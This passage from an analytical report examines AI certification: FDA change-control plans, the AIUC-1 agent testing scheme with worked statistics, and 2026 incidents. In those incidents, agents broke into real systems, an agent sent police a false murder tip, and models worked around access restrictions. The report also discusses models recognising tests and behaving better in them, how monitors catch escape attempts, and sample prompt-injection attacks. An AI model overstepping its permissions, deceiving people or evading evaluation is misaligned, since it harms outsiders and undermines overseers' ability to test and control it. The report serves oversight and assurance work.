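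Reassessing every change is expensive and still misses whatever the assessment doesn't measure. A certifier that repeated OpenAI's evaluations would have got the same good results. UL requires clients to report every change but reassesses only those it selects, which avoids most of the cost. AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, relies on quarterly retesting instead.

### Reassessing above a threshold

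A threshold rule limits reassessment to changes that matter. The EU AI Act's "substantial modification" is one such threshold, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has long used another. For many devices, the manufacturer needs to make a new submission to the FDA if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or if the intended use changes in a major way. Under such a rule, Larkfield might need four reassessments a year instead of 473.

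Somebody has to judge how much a change matters before seeing its effects. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. If OpenAI had been applying a threshold, it would probably have judged the update too small to meet it. One lesson it drew afterwards was that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

A numerical threshold leaves less to judgement, but small changes can add up. Suppose the certified assistant gives wrong answers to 1 per cent of questions about disconnection, and Larkfield needs a reassessment if an update raises that rate by more than 0.5 percentage points. Six updates that each add 0.4 points would raise the rate to 3.4 per cent without any of them requiring a reassessment. Comparing each update with the version the certifier assessed, rather than the previous one, would trigger a reassessment at the second update.

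That fix works only for qualities that somebody measures. The wrong-answer rate could stay at 1 per cent while the assistant became much more likely to agree with a householder who wrongly insists that she has already paid.

### Approving a plan for future changes

The FDA also has a way to approve changes before anyone makes them. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan together with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission. Congress wrote this power into law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to use it for devices with AI. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and the 2025 edition asks for the same three parts:

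1. A description of each planned change, including how the device should perform afterwards.
2. A protocol for making and testing the changes. It covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their pass marks, and how the manufacturer will release updates and inform users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the retrained version must give significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it catches) must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

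The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original software catches 90 per cent of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points. The manufacturer has to show that the new version catches at least 88 per cent. In a test on 1,000 emergencies, the new version catches 900, or 90 per cent. Sampling error matters here, and the approximate lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is

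0.90 − 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.881.

That is above 88 per cent, so the update passes. If the manufacturer had tested the update on only 200 emergencies and it had caught 180, the rate would be the same, but the lower end would be about 85.8 per cent and the update would fail. The plan requires the manufacturer to collect enough evidence, and because it compares each update with the original device, small losses can't accumulate unnoticed.

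The FDA keeps these plans narrow, recommending a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, all within the device's intended use. In another example, the maker of software that analyses skin lesions may add new smartphones whose cameras meet the specification in its plan. It needs a new submission to add a heat-sensing camera or to release a version that patients use themselves, because the authorised software is for primary healthcare providers. A manufacturer of ventilator software also needs a new submission if it makes a planned change but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the 2025 edition includes a flowchart for deciding such cases.

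A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks much more than the loss of a mark, because the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers use the labelling to tell users that the device has such a plan and to describe the changes made under it. UL's service terms contain no comparable duty to tell a product's users about an update.

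The main burden comes at the beginning, when the manufacturer has to work out its changes and tests and the regulator has to assess them all. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum acknowledged this extra complexity in a document of 6 August 2026 on how regulators can adopt such plans. Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, reports that the forum expects most revisions of a plan to need a fresh authorisation and warns that differences between countries may complicate the process for manufacturers. A plan also has to be specific enough for the regulator to properly assess the changes it allows, but not so specific that it soon goes out of date.

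Once the FDA has authorised a plan, it doesn't intend to review again whether the changes made under it were adequate, so the plan has to contain the right tests. If ChatGPT had operated under a plan whose tests were OpenAI's existing evaluations, the April update could well have passed. The plan might still have caught the update, because its protocol has to describe how the manufacturer retrains its model, and training on thumbs-up ratings was new. OpenAI would have had to go back to the regulator, which might have asked what happens to a model when people reward it for agreeing with them.

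Plans suit products with a narrow purpose and an agreed measure of error, such as the intensive-care alarm. Writing one for everything people ask ChatGPT would be very difficult. Larkfield's assistant falls between the two. Its plan could allow prompt edits and a new language model as long as the assistant does no worse than the certified version on a fixed set of conversations about disconnection. The FDA's guidance also prompts manufacturers to say how they will watch for unexpected problems after an update and when they will go back to an earlier version. Larkfield could commit to restoring the old version if complaints about disconnection double in a week. The householder who mixes Polish and English may still get the wrong answer, but this rule would limit how many others get it after her.

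## AIUC-1: certifying AI agents by testing them

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, tests a product before certifying it and again every three months, whereas UL relies mostly on documents and on tests that the applicant ran itself. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a co-founder of Anthropic. Insurance Journal (2025) described three connected offerings: a standard called AIUC-1, audits against it, and liability insurance for companies whose AI agents fail.

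An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as giving answers. Suppose Larkfield has now made its assistant an agent by giving it the tool that sets up payment plans, and wants an AIUC-1 certificate.

### What the standard requires

In July 2026 AIUC sent the text of its standard to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* contains 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The last area covers misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs holds a certificate. In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, ElevenLabs writer Limebear counts 130 controls under these requirements, half of them optional. Which controls apply depends on what the agent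 can do.

Most of the requirements would look familiar to an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor. Larkfield needs a data policy, a list of risks, a named person to approve each kind of change, and a plan for what to do when the assistant causes harm. But six of the 51 require outsiders to test the agent at least every three months:

| What the outsiders test | What they might try on Larkfield's assistant |
|---|---|
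| Resistance to attack | Hide text in a supplier's web page that tells the assistant to reveal another customer's debts |
| Harmful replies, such as high-risk advice, bias or deception | Ask whether it is safe to ignore a disconnection notice |
| Replies outside the intended subject | Ask which party to vote for |
| Other serious risks on the company's own list | Ask whether last year's payment plan still prevents disconnection |
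| Invented facts | Ask how to apply to a hardship fund that doesn't exist |
| Misuse of tools | Ask for a payment plan on a neighbour's account |

These tests produce evidence that ISO/IEC 42001 auditors and IEEE assessors are not required to collect. The tests could include the householder's question in mixed Polish and English if someone at Larkfield or AIUC thinks to add it.

In the text it sent to the FSB, AIUC tells companies to document the results and track the fixes, but sets no maximum failure rate. It advises banks to record an acceptance criterion for each test and lets each bank decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. That is reasonable for a bank that receives the full report, but a householder who sees only the badge can't tell whether the assistant failed one test in a thousand or one in twenty.

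For misuse, the main evidence is test results from the developer of the underlying model, so Larkfield would mostly pass on someone else's findings. Larkfield must log what the assistant does, but monitoring its behaviour across the listed risks is optional. So although AIUC-1 requires outside testing, companies can skip some of the work that would turn their logs into evidence about real use.

### Choosing the agent

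AIUC-1 doesn't define an agent, so the company seeking certification decides what counts as one and which one to certify. The security executive Zeltser lists this among the scheme's weaknesses in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, and adds that the company also chooses which tools and data flows are in scope. According to an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, such as those that act with little supervision or handle sensitive data. However, a company that mainly wants the badge has a reason to start with its least risky agent.

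AIUC told the FSB that an assessment of an agent should cover the model version, the prompts, the sources the agent retrieves, its memory, its tools and permissions, and the points at which a person must approve an action. It added that testing only the underlying model can't establish whether a company has the deployed system under control. Larkfield's buyers would learn far more from a scope statement that named all these items than from one that read "customer-service agent".

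Platforms make this harder for buyers. If Larkfield builds its assistant on ElevenLabs' certified platform, it adds its own prompts and payment tool, which nobody tested when ElevenLabs got its certificate. Limebear writes that companies in this position already meet up to 75 per cent of the requirements and can seek their own certificate. The Italian property site Immobiliare.it did so in four weeks, and its engineers spent less than two hours configuring the tests.

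### Who audits and who tests

Certification takes most companies four to eight weeks. AIUC first helps the applicant find and close gaps in its policies and safeguards. It then runs attacks against the live system. An outside audit firm examines the controls, and AIUC reviews the file and issues the certificate. Limebear writes that the auditor makes the final decision, but AIUC is probably the better authority on who issues its certificates.

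The audit firm's part can be narrow. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers clients an "Operational Controls Audit", which covers governance, policies, processes and controls. But the auditor must also review production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional approval for the scheme. By contrast, ISO/IEC 42001 clients can sometimes withhold their source code.

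AIUC-1 is looser about independence than ISO/IEC 42001 certification. AIUC accredits the auditors for its own scheme, whereas a body such as UKAS, which sells no certificates, accredits ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. Those certifiers are also not allowed to advise their clients on AI, while AIUC helps applicants fix gaps in their safeguards and then tests the result. This help probably improves the safeguards, but it means AIUC's testers have to judge whether their colleagues' advice worked.

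### Between one retest and the next

The certificate lasts 12 months, after which the full audit takes place again. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

At 473 changes a year, Larkfield would make about 118 changes between retests. If it replaces its language model the day after a retest, the new model could handle 3.6 million conversations before an outsider tests it. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might not arrive until after 12 million conversations, and might not test the model then.

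In the meantime, Larkfield relies on its own testing. It has to decide which changes need formal approval and test those before release. AIUC's guidance suggests that these include a change of model, significant edits to the prompt, changes to safeguards, and anything that moves evaluation scores by 10 per cent in either direction. AIUC recommended a longer list of triggers to the FSB, including changes to retrieved data, memory and permissions, and near misses.

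AIUC can also update the standard each quarter, so two companies with valid certificates may have met different editions. Updating helps the tests cover new attacks, but it makes products somewhat harder for buyers to compare.

### What certificate holders have published

UiPath, which sells software that automates office work, reports in *AIUC-1 certification* that outside testers ran more than 2,000 scenarios on its products Agents, Autopilot, and IXP, which extracts data from documents. Schellman, which also audited UiPath for ISO/IEC 42001, examined the policies and controls. ElevenLabs reports 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Neither company says how many tests its agents failed. Limebear writes that the scheme produces pass and fail rates for each category, so buyers can ask for them.

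Fieldguide (2026), a later holder that makes AI software for audit and advisory firms, is less specific. It announced its certificate in May 2026 and describes certification as involving "thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real-world incidents". That describes the scheme in general and gives no count for Fieldguide's own agents. Elsewhere, Fieldguide warns buyers that a supplier can hold a certificate for a general-purpose chatbot while the agent that does the client's work remains untested.

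Companies that earn AIUC-1 certification tend to announce that they are the first in their field to do so. UiPath was the first enterprise automation company, ElevenLabs the first voice-AI company, and KPMG the first of the Big Four accounting firms. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine, an accounting-software company, became the first certified "agentic financial operations platform" in November. The chance to be first is a good reason to get certified early, but being first reveals little about a company's agents.

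UiPath makes the strongest claim about what the mark means. It writes that AIUC-1 validates agent behaviour, "proving that the technical safeguards we've built actually work when put to the test". The phrase "when put to the test" is an important limit, because the tests can show only that the safeguards worked in those 2,000 scenarios. AIUC was more careful when it wrote to the FSB that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety.

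The published accounts also don't establish how much the holders changed. AIUC's process includes a stage for fixing gaps before the tests, so some change is likely. Failure rates before and after that stage would show how much the fixes achieved. Immobiliare.it's two hours of engineering could mean ElevenLabs had already built good safeguards into its platform, or that certification required little more.

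### What 5,000 clean tests can show

Suppose AIUC runs 5,000 tests on Larkfield's assistant and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 5,000 tests the bound is 3 ÷ 5,000, or 0.06 per cent. The result is compatible with up to 600 failures in a million conversations, or 24 a day at Larkfield. AIUC would need 120,000 tests without a failure to lower the bound to one failure a day.

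A few failures raise the upper bound considerably. With five failures in 5,000 tests, the observed rate is 0.1 per cent and the upper bound is about 0.21 per cent, or 2,100 failures in a million. The number of tests is therefore of little use without the number of failures. Still, 5,000 tests with a published failure count would be far better evidence about behaviour than anything IEEE's Case for Ethics requires.

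The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the conversations the assistant will have, but AIUC deliberately chooses its scenarios, which are mostly attacks and other difficult cases. An agent that passes them might do much better with ordinary householders, who rarely try to trick it. It could also do worse, because householders do things that attackers don't. If one conversation in 200 mixes Polish and English, and the assistant gives wrong advice in a fifth of those, it will fail 40 times a day, well above the calculated limit of 24. None of these failures would show up in 5,000 tests conducted only in English.

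The total also doesn't show how few tests each category may have had. If ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests were spread evenly, each of the 14 categories had about 417. With no failures in a category, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 ÷ 417, or 0.72 per cent, which is up to 7,200 failures in a million relevant conversations. UiPath's 2,000 scenarios average about 667 for each of its three products, before any division into categories. A buyer who cares mostly about data leaks needs to know how many of the tests were for data leaks.

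Tests can also be so similar that they add little information. If AIUC wrote 50 wordings of each of 100 different attacks, it would have 5,000 tests. But if the assistant handles all 50 wordings of an attack the same way, AIUC has learned about as much as it would from 100 tests, and the bound is 3 per cent.

Suppose the assistant fails 40 of the 5,000 tests, Larkfield repairs it, and AIUC repeats the same tests and finds no failures. The bound no longer applies, because Larkfield has adjusted the assistant to those tests. AIUC would need new scenarios to find out whether the repair works more widely. Larkfield cannot add up four quarterly rounds and advertise 20,000 clean tests unless the assistant stayed the same all year. These calculations also do not account for a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it.

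### Being right once and being right every time

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one pass doesn't mean the agent will pass again. Suppose AIUC writes 500 scenarios for Larkfield's assistant. The assistant always handles 400 correctly but gets each of the other 100 wrong one time in ten. If AIUC runs every scenario once, it will see about 490 passes, or 98 per cent. If it runs every scenario ten times and counts only those the assistant passes every time, the number drops to about 435, or 87 per cent.

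The share of failed scenarios thus rises from 2 per cent to 13 per cent under the stricter rule for the same assistant. The gap depends on how the failures are spread across scenarios. An assistant that always failed the same ten scenarios and always passed the other 490 would score 98 per cent under both rules, and Larkfield would know exactly what to fix. A certifier that runs each scenario once can't tell this assistant from the first.

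Running each scenario once gives a sound estimate of the average failure rate if the scenarios are representative, but it is a poor way to find out which scenarios are safe. An assistant that answers a particular question wrongly one time in ten will pass a single test of it 90 per cent of the time, and the report will then list the question as passed. Ten runs would expose the problem about 65 per cent of the time, and thirty runs about 96 per cent.

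Repeated testing matters most for attacks, because attackers can try again. Suppose a hidden instruction gets the assistant to reveal a customer's debts only once in 100 attempts. A single test will almost certainly miss this, but someone who tries 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, unless Larkfield notices and blocks the attempts. For this kind of failure, the number of attempts the agent can withstand is much more informative than the failure rate per conversation.

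Neither UiPath nor Limebear reports how many times the testers ran each scenario. A report would be much more useful if it gave both the average pass rate and the share of scenarios the agent passed on every run. To produce these figures, AIUC would mainly need more computing time.

### The company that tests also insures

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser considers these incentives the scheme's most serious structural problem, and cites Zack Korman's argument that they create a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC loses customers if its standard is demanding or applicants fail its tests. The applicant also chooses its auditor, and audit firms want repeat business. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that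 rate them, a practice that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

Some certificate holders also contribute to the standard. UiPath is a "Founding Technical Contributor", and ElevenLabs contributes to the requirements for voice agents. These companies know a lot about how AI agents fail, but they also have an interest in requirements that their own products can meet.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC loses money if a certified agent fails. At its launch, AIUC also said it would tie the price and availability of cover to the audit results, so safer systems would get better terms. A rating agency before 2008 had no comparable stake in the bonds it rated. UL's liability is capped, so it mostly risks its reputation. An insurer that has to pay claims has a more direct reason to test properly, and it learns from each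 claim what its tests missed.

How well this works depends on who pays the claims. Suppose AIUC earns $40,000 a year from certifying a company, and a lenient certificate would add $100,000 a year to expected claims. AIUC loses $60,000 by being lenient if it pays every claim, but gains $30,000 if other insurers pay 90 per cent, because its share of the extra claims is then only $10,000. In Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, says that "leading insurers" are offering the cover, which suggests that other companies carry at least some of the risk.

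Those insurers can protect themselves better than any householder can, by demanding AIUC's test results, charging more or refusing to renew. But claims may take years to arrive, while AIUC collects its fees now. If many certified agents use the same language model, one fault could produce claims against all of them at once, and AIUC, as a young company, can lose only the money it has. AIUC itself warned the FSB that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence".

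Insurance also gives a certifier more reason to test for harms that lead to claims. A leak of 50,000 customer records would be expensive for the insurer. The householder who lost her electricity costs it nothing if she never discovers that the assistant was wrong, or decides that a claim isn't worth the trouble. A certifier that followed only its insurance incentives would test hard for data leaks and perhaps neglect bad advice to people who rarely sue. If a certificate holder buys no cover, AIUC risks only its reputation, even in a data leak. UiPath's article doesn't mention insurance.

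The reply therefore answers part of the criticism. Providing the insurance gives AIUC a reason to avoid certifying agents likely to cause large insured losses. The reply would be more convincing if AIUC published how much of each loss it bears, along with the claims against certified agents. It would help more if another organisation ran the tests or decided on certificates, while AIUC kept the standard and the insurance. In October 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, announced a joint assurance certification, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The AICPA already governs SOC 2, a widely used report on how companies protect data. Its involvement would reduce the conflict of interest if it gained the power to overrule AIUC on a test or a certificate.

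## Agent incidents of 2026: behaviour that appeared outside the tests

AIUC tests an agent on scenarios written in advance. During 2026, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real computer systems and sent a police force a false murder tip, in situations nobody had planned. Both companies have published accounts of these incidents, so we can examine what a certificate could have shown beforehand.

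### What the agents did

On 18 July, Anthropic was sending Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to randomly selected web pages, where it had to think up a task and carry it out. One was a Philadelphia police page with a form asking for information about an unsolved murder. Claude filled it in as a witness who recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden Claude to log in anywhere, open accounts, give out personal data, buy things or make destructive submissions, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator.

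Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour: Claude submitted sensitive forms, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. The police tip hardly fits that explanation, since Claude could have chosen a different task.

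In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Its best-documented case began with a request to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models accessed four Australian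 agencies that month.

Anthropic had already disclosed four incidents that it considers much more severe than those in its October report. They happened during hacking exercises in which Claude had to retrieve hidden data from a network. Anthropic had told Claude that the network was simulated and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it online, and Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

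The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, observed similar behaviour when it gave Claude Mythos 5 such an exercise. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's generally released models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

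### Late detection and late reporting

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the affected party heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September, after 84 days |
| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October, after 81 days |
| Earliest known break-in during a hacking exercise | January | August | By 9 September |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the police tip in its own test logs. The police called the delay "unacceptable". OpenAI has apologised for its handling of the Australian incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

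Neither company was looking for these particular events. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of past runs, which it started after one of its models hacked the company Hugging Face in July. That hack also prompted Anthropic's first review, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. That review missed a set of transcripts that contained the January break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff noticed the gap while assembling records to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

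A management-system auditor could have found some of these weaknesses in advance. An auditor might ask who reads the logs when Claude is used on live websites, and how soon. If the answer was that staff would read them eventually, the false tip would have been less surprising. The hacking exercises had an even plainer weakness. The same outside partner, Irregular, had built all of them, and Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, attributes the live connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to control what its suppliers do. An auditor could have asked, without knowing anything about language models, how Anthropic had checked that the network was offline.

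The standard lets each company set its own monitoring plan. If a plan says that staff review test logs every quarter, a tip can go unnoticed for 72 days without breaching the plan.

An auditor would also have struggled to find the incidents by sampling. After discovering the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An auditor who picked 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 1 in 481,000 chance of picking any particular transcript. An auditor can realistically check only whether the company searches, how thoroughly it does so, and what it does with the results.

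The reporting rules in ISO/IEC 42001 also leave a gap. One control calls for a documented plan for telling users about incidents, but the Philadelphia police weren't using Claude, and Services Australia, which runs Medicare, wasn't OpenAI's customer here. Another calls for the company to work out what it must report to other interested parties. If no law or contract requires a report, a company could satisfy that control and still tell those parties late.

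### Whether any certificate was wrong

Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate dates from January 2025, and the company still listed it in July 2026, the month of the police tip. The scope statement determines whether the certificate covered the test that produced the tip, but Anthropic did not include that statement in its announcement. A scope covering the development of Claude would probably include internal tests, while one covering the commercial products might not. AISI's exercise took place outside Anthropic's organisation, so a certificate for Anthropic's management system did not cover how AISI had set it up.

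It is less clear which AI certificates OpenAI held in June. A certificate for its business products might not have covered an internal agent in training. A product scheme such as UL's or AIUC-1 would have been even less likely to apply, because it covers a named product with particular safeguards, and this agent ran without the usual ones.

The incidents therefore probably didn't make any certified statement false, since a company can meet every requirement of ISO/IEC 42001 and still have incidents. Anthropic logged the run, found the tip, told the police and changed its procedures, which is roughly what the standard requires after an incident. Its earlier claim that the certified framework includes testing and monitoring to verify that systems "behave as intended" is also still true, strictly speaking, although the testing and monitoring took ten weeks to turn up a false witness statement.

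The people affected would have wanted a quite different statement, such as "this company's agents will not enter other people's systems or lie to them". The incidents would have disproved it immediately. None of the main schemes attests to it, and a certifier would have struggled to find evidence for it.

### Why nobody had tested for it

Emergent behaviour is behaviour that the developer did not intend and that the certifier's requirements and tests did not anticipate. Many researchers use the term more broadly, for any ability that appears as models grow. Anthropic's instructions to Haiku show how a list of prohibitions can miss such behaviour. They were written with the risks of unfamiliar websites in mind, and banned logins, accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions. An auditor would probably have approved of the list. Claude then submitted a false tip, which the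 list prohibited only if a false tip counts as destructive.

People write certification requirements in much the same way, based on harms they have already seen or imagined. Broader wording helps somewhat, since a rule against making false statements to real people would have covered the police form even if nobody had thought of police forms. But the certifier would still have to choose situations in which to test whether the agent follows the rule, and the agent may behave differently in others. For example, a chatbot that declines to write a fake product review may still invent a murder witness.

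The developers could have foreseen some of this. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025), published nine months before the tip, describes assessments of how safely the model works on its own and of its tendency to take shortcuts to complete tests. So Anthropic knew that a model under pressure to finish a task may finish it in the wrong way, though not that this would one day involve a homicide inquiry. A certifier could reasonably have asked for more tests of persistence on realistic websites. Those tests would have had a fair chance of revealing something like the fee-dodging, but would have been less likely to reveal something like the false tip.

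Tarre reports that the first three break-ins occurred in six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or one in 23,501. At that rate, a certifier that ran 5,000 tests would see no incident about four times out of five. In AISI's exercise the rate was 9 in 43, or 21 per cent, so ten runs would have revealed the behaviour about nine times out of ten. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because several models took part in Anthropic's runs and many of those runs may never have reached the internet. Still, they suggest that the choice of situation can matter far more than the number of tests. Even a very large number of test conversations about electricity bills could fail to show how Mythos 5 behaves in a hacking exercise with a live internet connection.

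AISI's test did find the behaviour, but it adversely affected outsiders who had not agreed to take part. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests, and Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Both decisions are sensible, but they make the tests less like real use, so a customer is more likely to encounter the next unforeseen behaviour before testers do.

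### When a model recognises a test

A certifier also has to consider evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* by asking models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both the model and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats, which is a concern for anyone who certifies agents. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the best of them would probably score higher now.

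A model's ability to recognise tests distorts the results only if it behaves differently in the tests it recognises. Suppose Larkfield's assistant gives wrong advice in 5 per cent of difficult conversations, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and answers those perfectly. In 1,000 difficult tests, the certifier would count about ten wrong answers, or 1 per cent. Householders with difficult questions would get wrong advice five times as often. Another 10,000 tests of the same kind would leave the error in place and make the certifier more confident in the wrong figure.

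Claude made the opposite mistake in the hacking exercises. It had been told it was in a simulation, and it treated real companies' systems as part of the exercise. A model might well behave worse in a test than in real use if it believes nobody can get hurt. In that case, test results would overstate how dangerous it is, and the break-ins would be partly the result of a misunderstanding.

Anthropic checked this by editing one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. It found that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. The mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation, at least for that transcript. Anthropic adds that the models never strayed from their assigned exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where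 nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for hacking, but no such instruction led to the police tip.

### Certifying the response instead

A defender of certification can answer that a company can prepare for behaviour it doesn't foresee. A hospital can't know which patient will collapse tonight, but an inspector can check that the alarms work and that staff respond to them. AI certificates could likewise require a company to monitor its agents, report incidents and be able to stop a system quickly. ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 already contain similar requirements, though AIUC-1 leaves some of the monitoring optional.

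Certifying safeguards is the best use of a certificate in this area, because much of how they work can be tested. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, an automatic filter, that looks for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a human. A certifier could plant 200 such attempts and count how many the classifier blocks. If it blocked 190, a buyer would have a measure of how well the safeguard works, which is much more useful than a policy document.

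The finding would cover only the kinds of attempt that the certifier planted. Monitors check for known signs of trouble, so they share some of the weakness in testing that they are meant to make up for. Based on Anthropic's description, this classifier probably wouldn't have flagged the police tip, because Claude had been given internet access deliberately and was only filling in a form.

The wider search of 481 million transcripts shows how hard it is to establish that a monitor misses few incidents. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. If a search misses a share m of incidents, the probability that it finds four out of four is (1 − m)⁴, which falls to 5 per cent when m is about 0.53. Judged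 by this result alone, the search could miss half of all such incidents. Planting several hundred artificial incidents would give a much tighter limit on m.

Reporting deadlines are easier to certify. If a scheme had required companies to tell affected parties within 15 days of finding an incident, Anthropic would have met the deadline by telling the police after nine days, while OpenAI, which took at least 29 days, would have missed it. But a deadline that starts on discovery would not cover the 72 days Anthropic took to notice the tip or the roughly 55 days the Medicare breach went unrecorded. If the scheme had also required companies to review the logs of every agent with internet access within 30 days, both would have failed. An auditor could check either deadline against dated records in an afternoon.

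Someone also has to read the incident report. OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia that staff checked once a day, and the message waited almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after it was sent. A certifier could ask a company to show that it knows whom to contact and has received a reply from them, which wouldn't cost much.

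Certifiers should judge a company by how hard it looks for incidents, how promptly it tells people about them, and whether the same kind of incident happens again. Anthropic knows about the January break-in because it went looking, and a company that never searches its logs will have a spotless record. If certifiers suspend certificates over the number of incidents reported, they will encourage companies to search less.

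Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry in October about new measures to prevent a repeat. An auditor could later confirm that the measures exist and that staff use them, but whether they work on an agent that tries something new is a question about behaviour.

The ability to stop a system is the most limited of these safeguards. An auditor can time how long staff take to shut an agent down after an alert, and a faster shutdown shows better preparation. But the Medicare agent acted at around four or five in the morning, Australian time, and OpenAI had no record of the breach until August, by which time the agent had finished.

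## Proposals for deeper audits of frontier AI developers

The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal, so an auditor who tested only OpenAI's public products would not have found it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published five months before the breach, proposes audits that would cover such agents. Auditors would examine the whole company, using non-public information. The proposal applies to developers of general-purpose AI that is at most a year behind the most capable. Its contributors include staff of METR, UL Solutions and AIUC, which might well carry out such audits.

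### Examining the whole company

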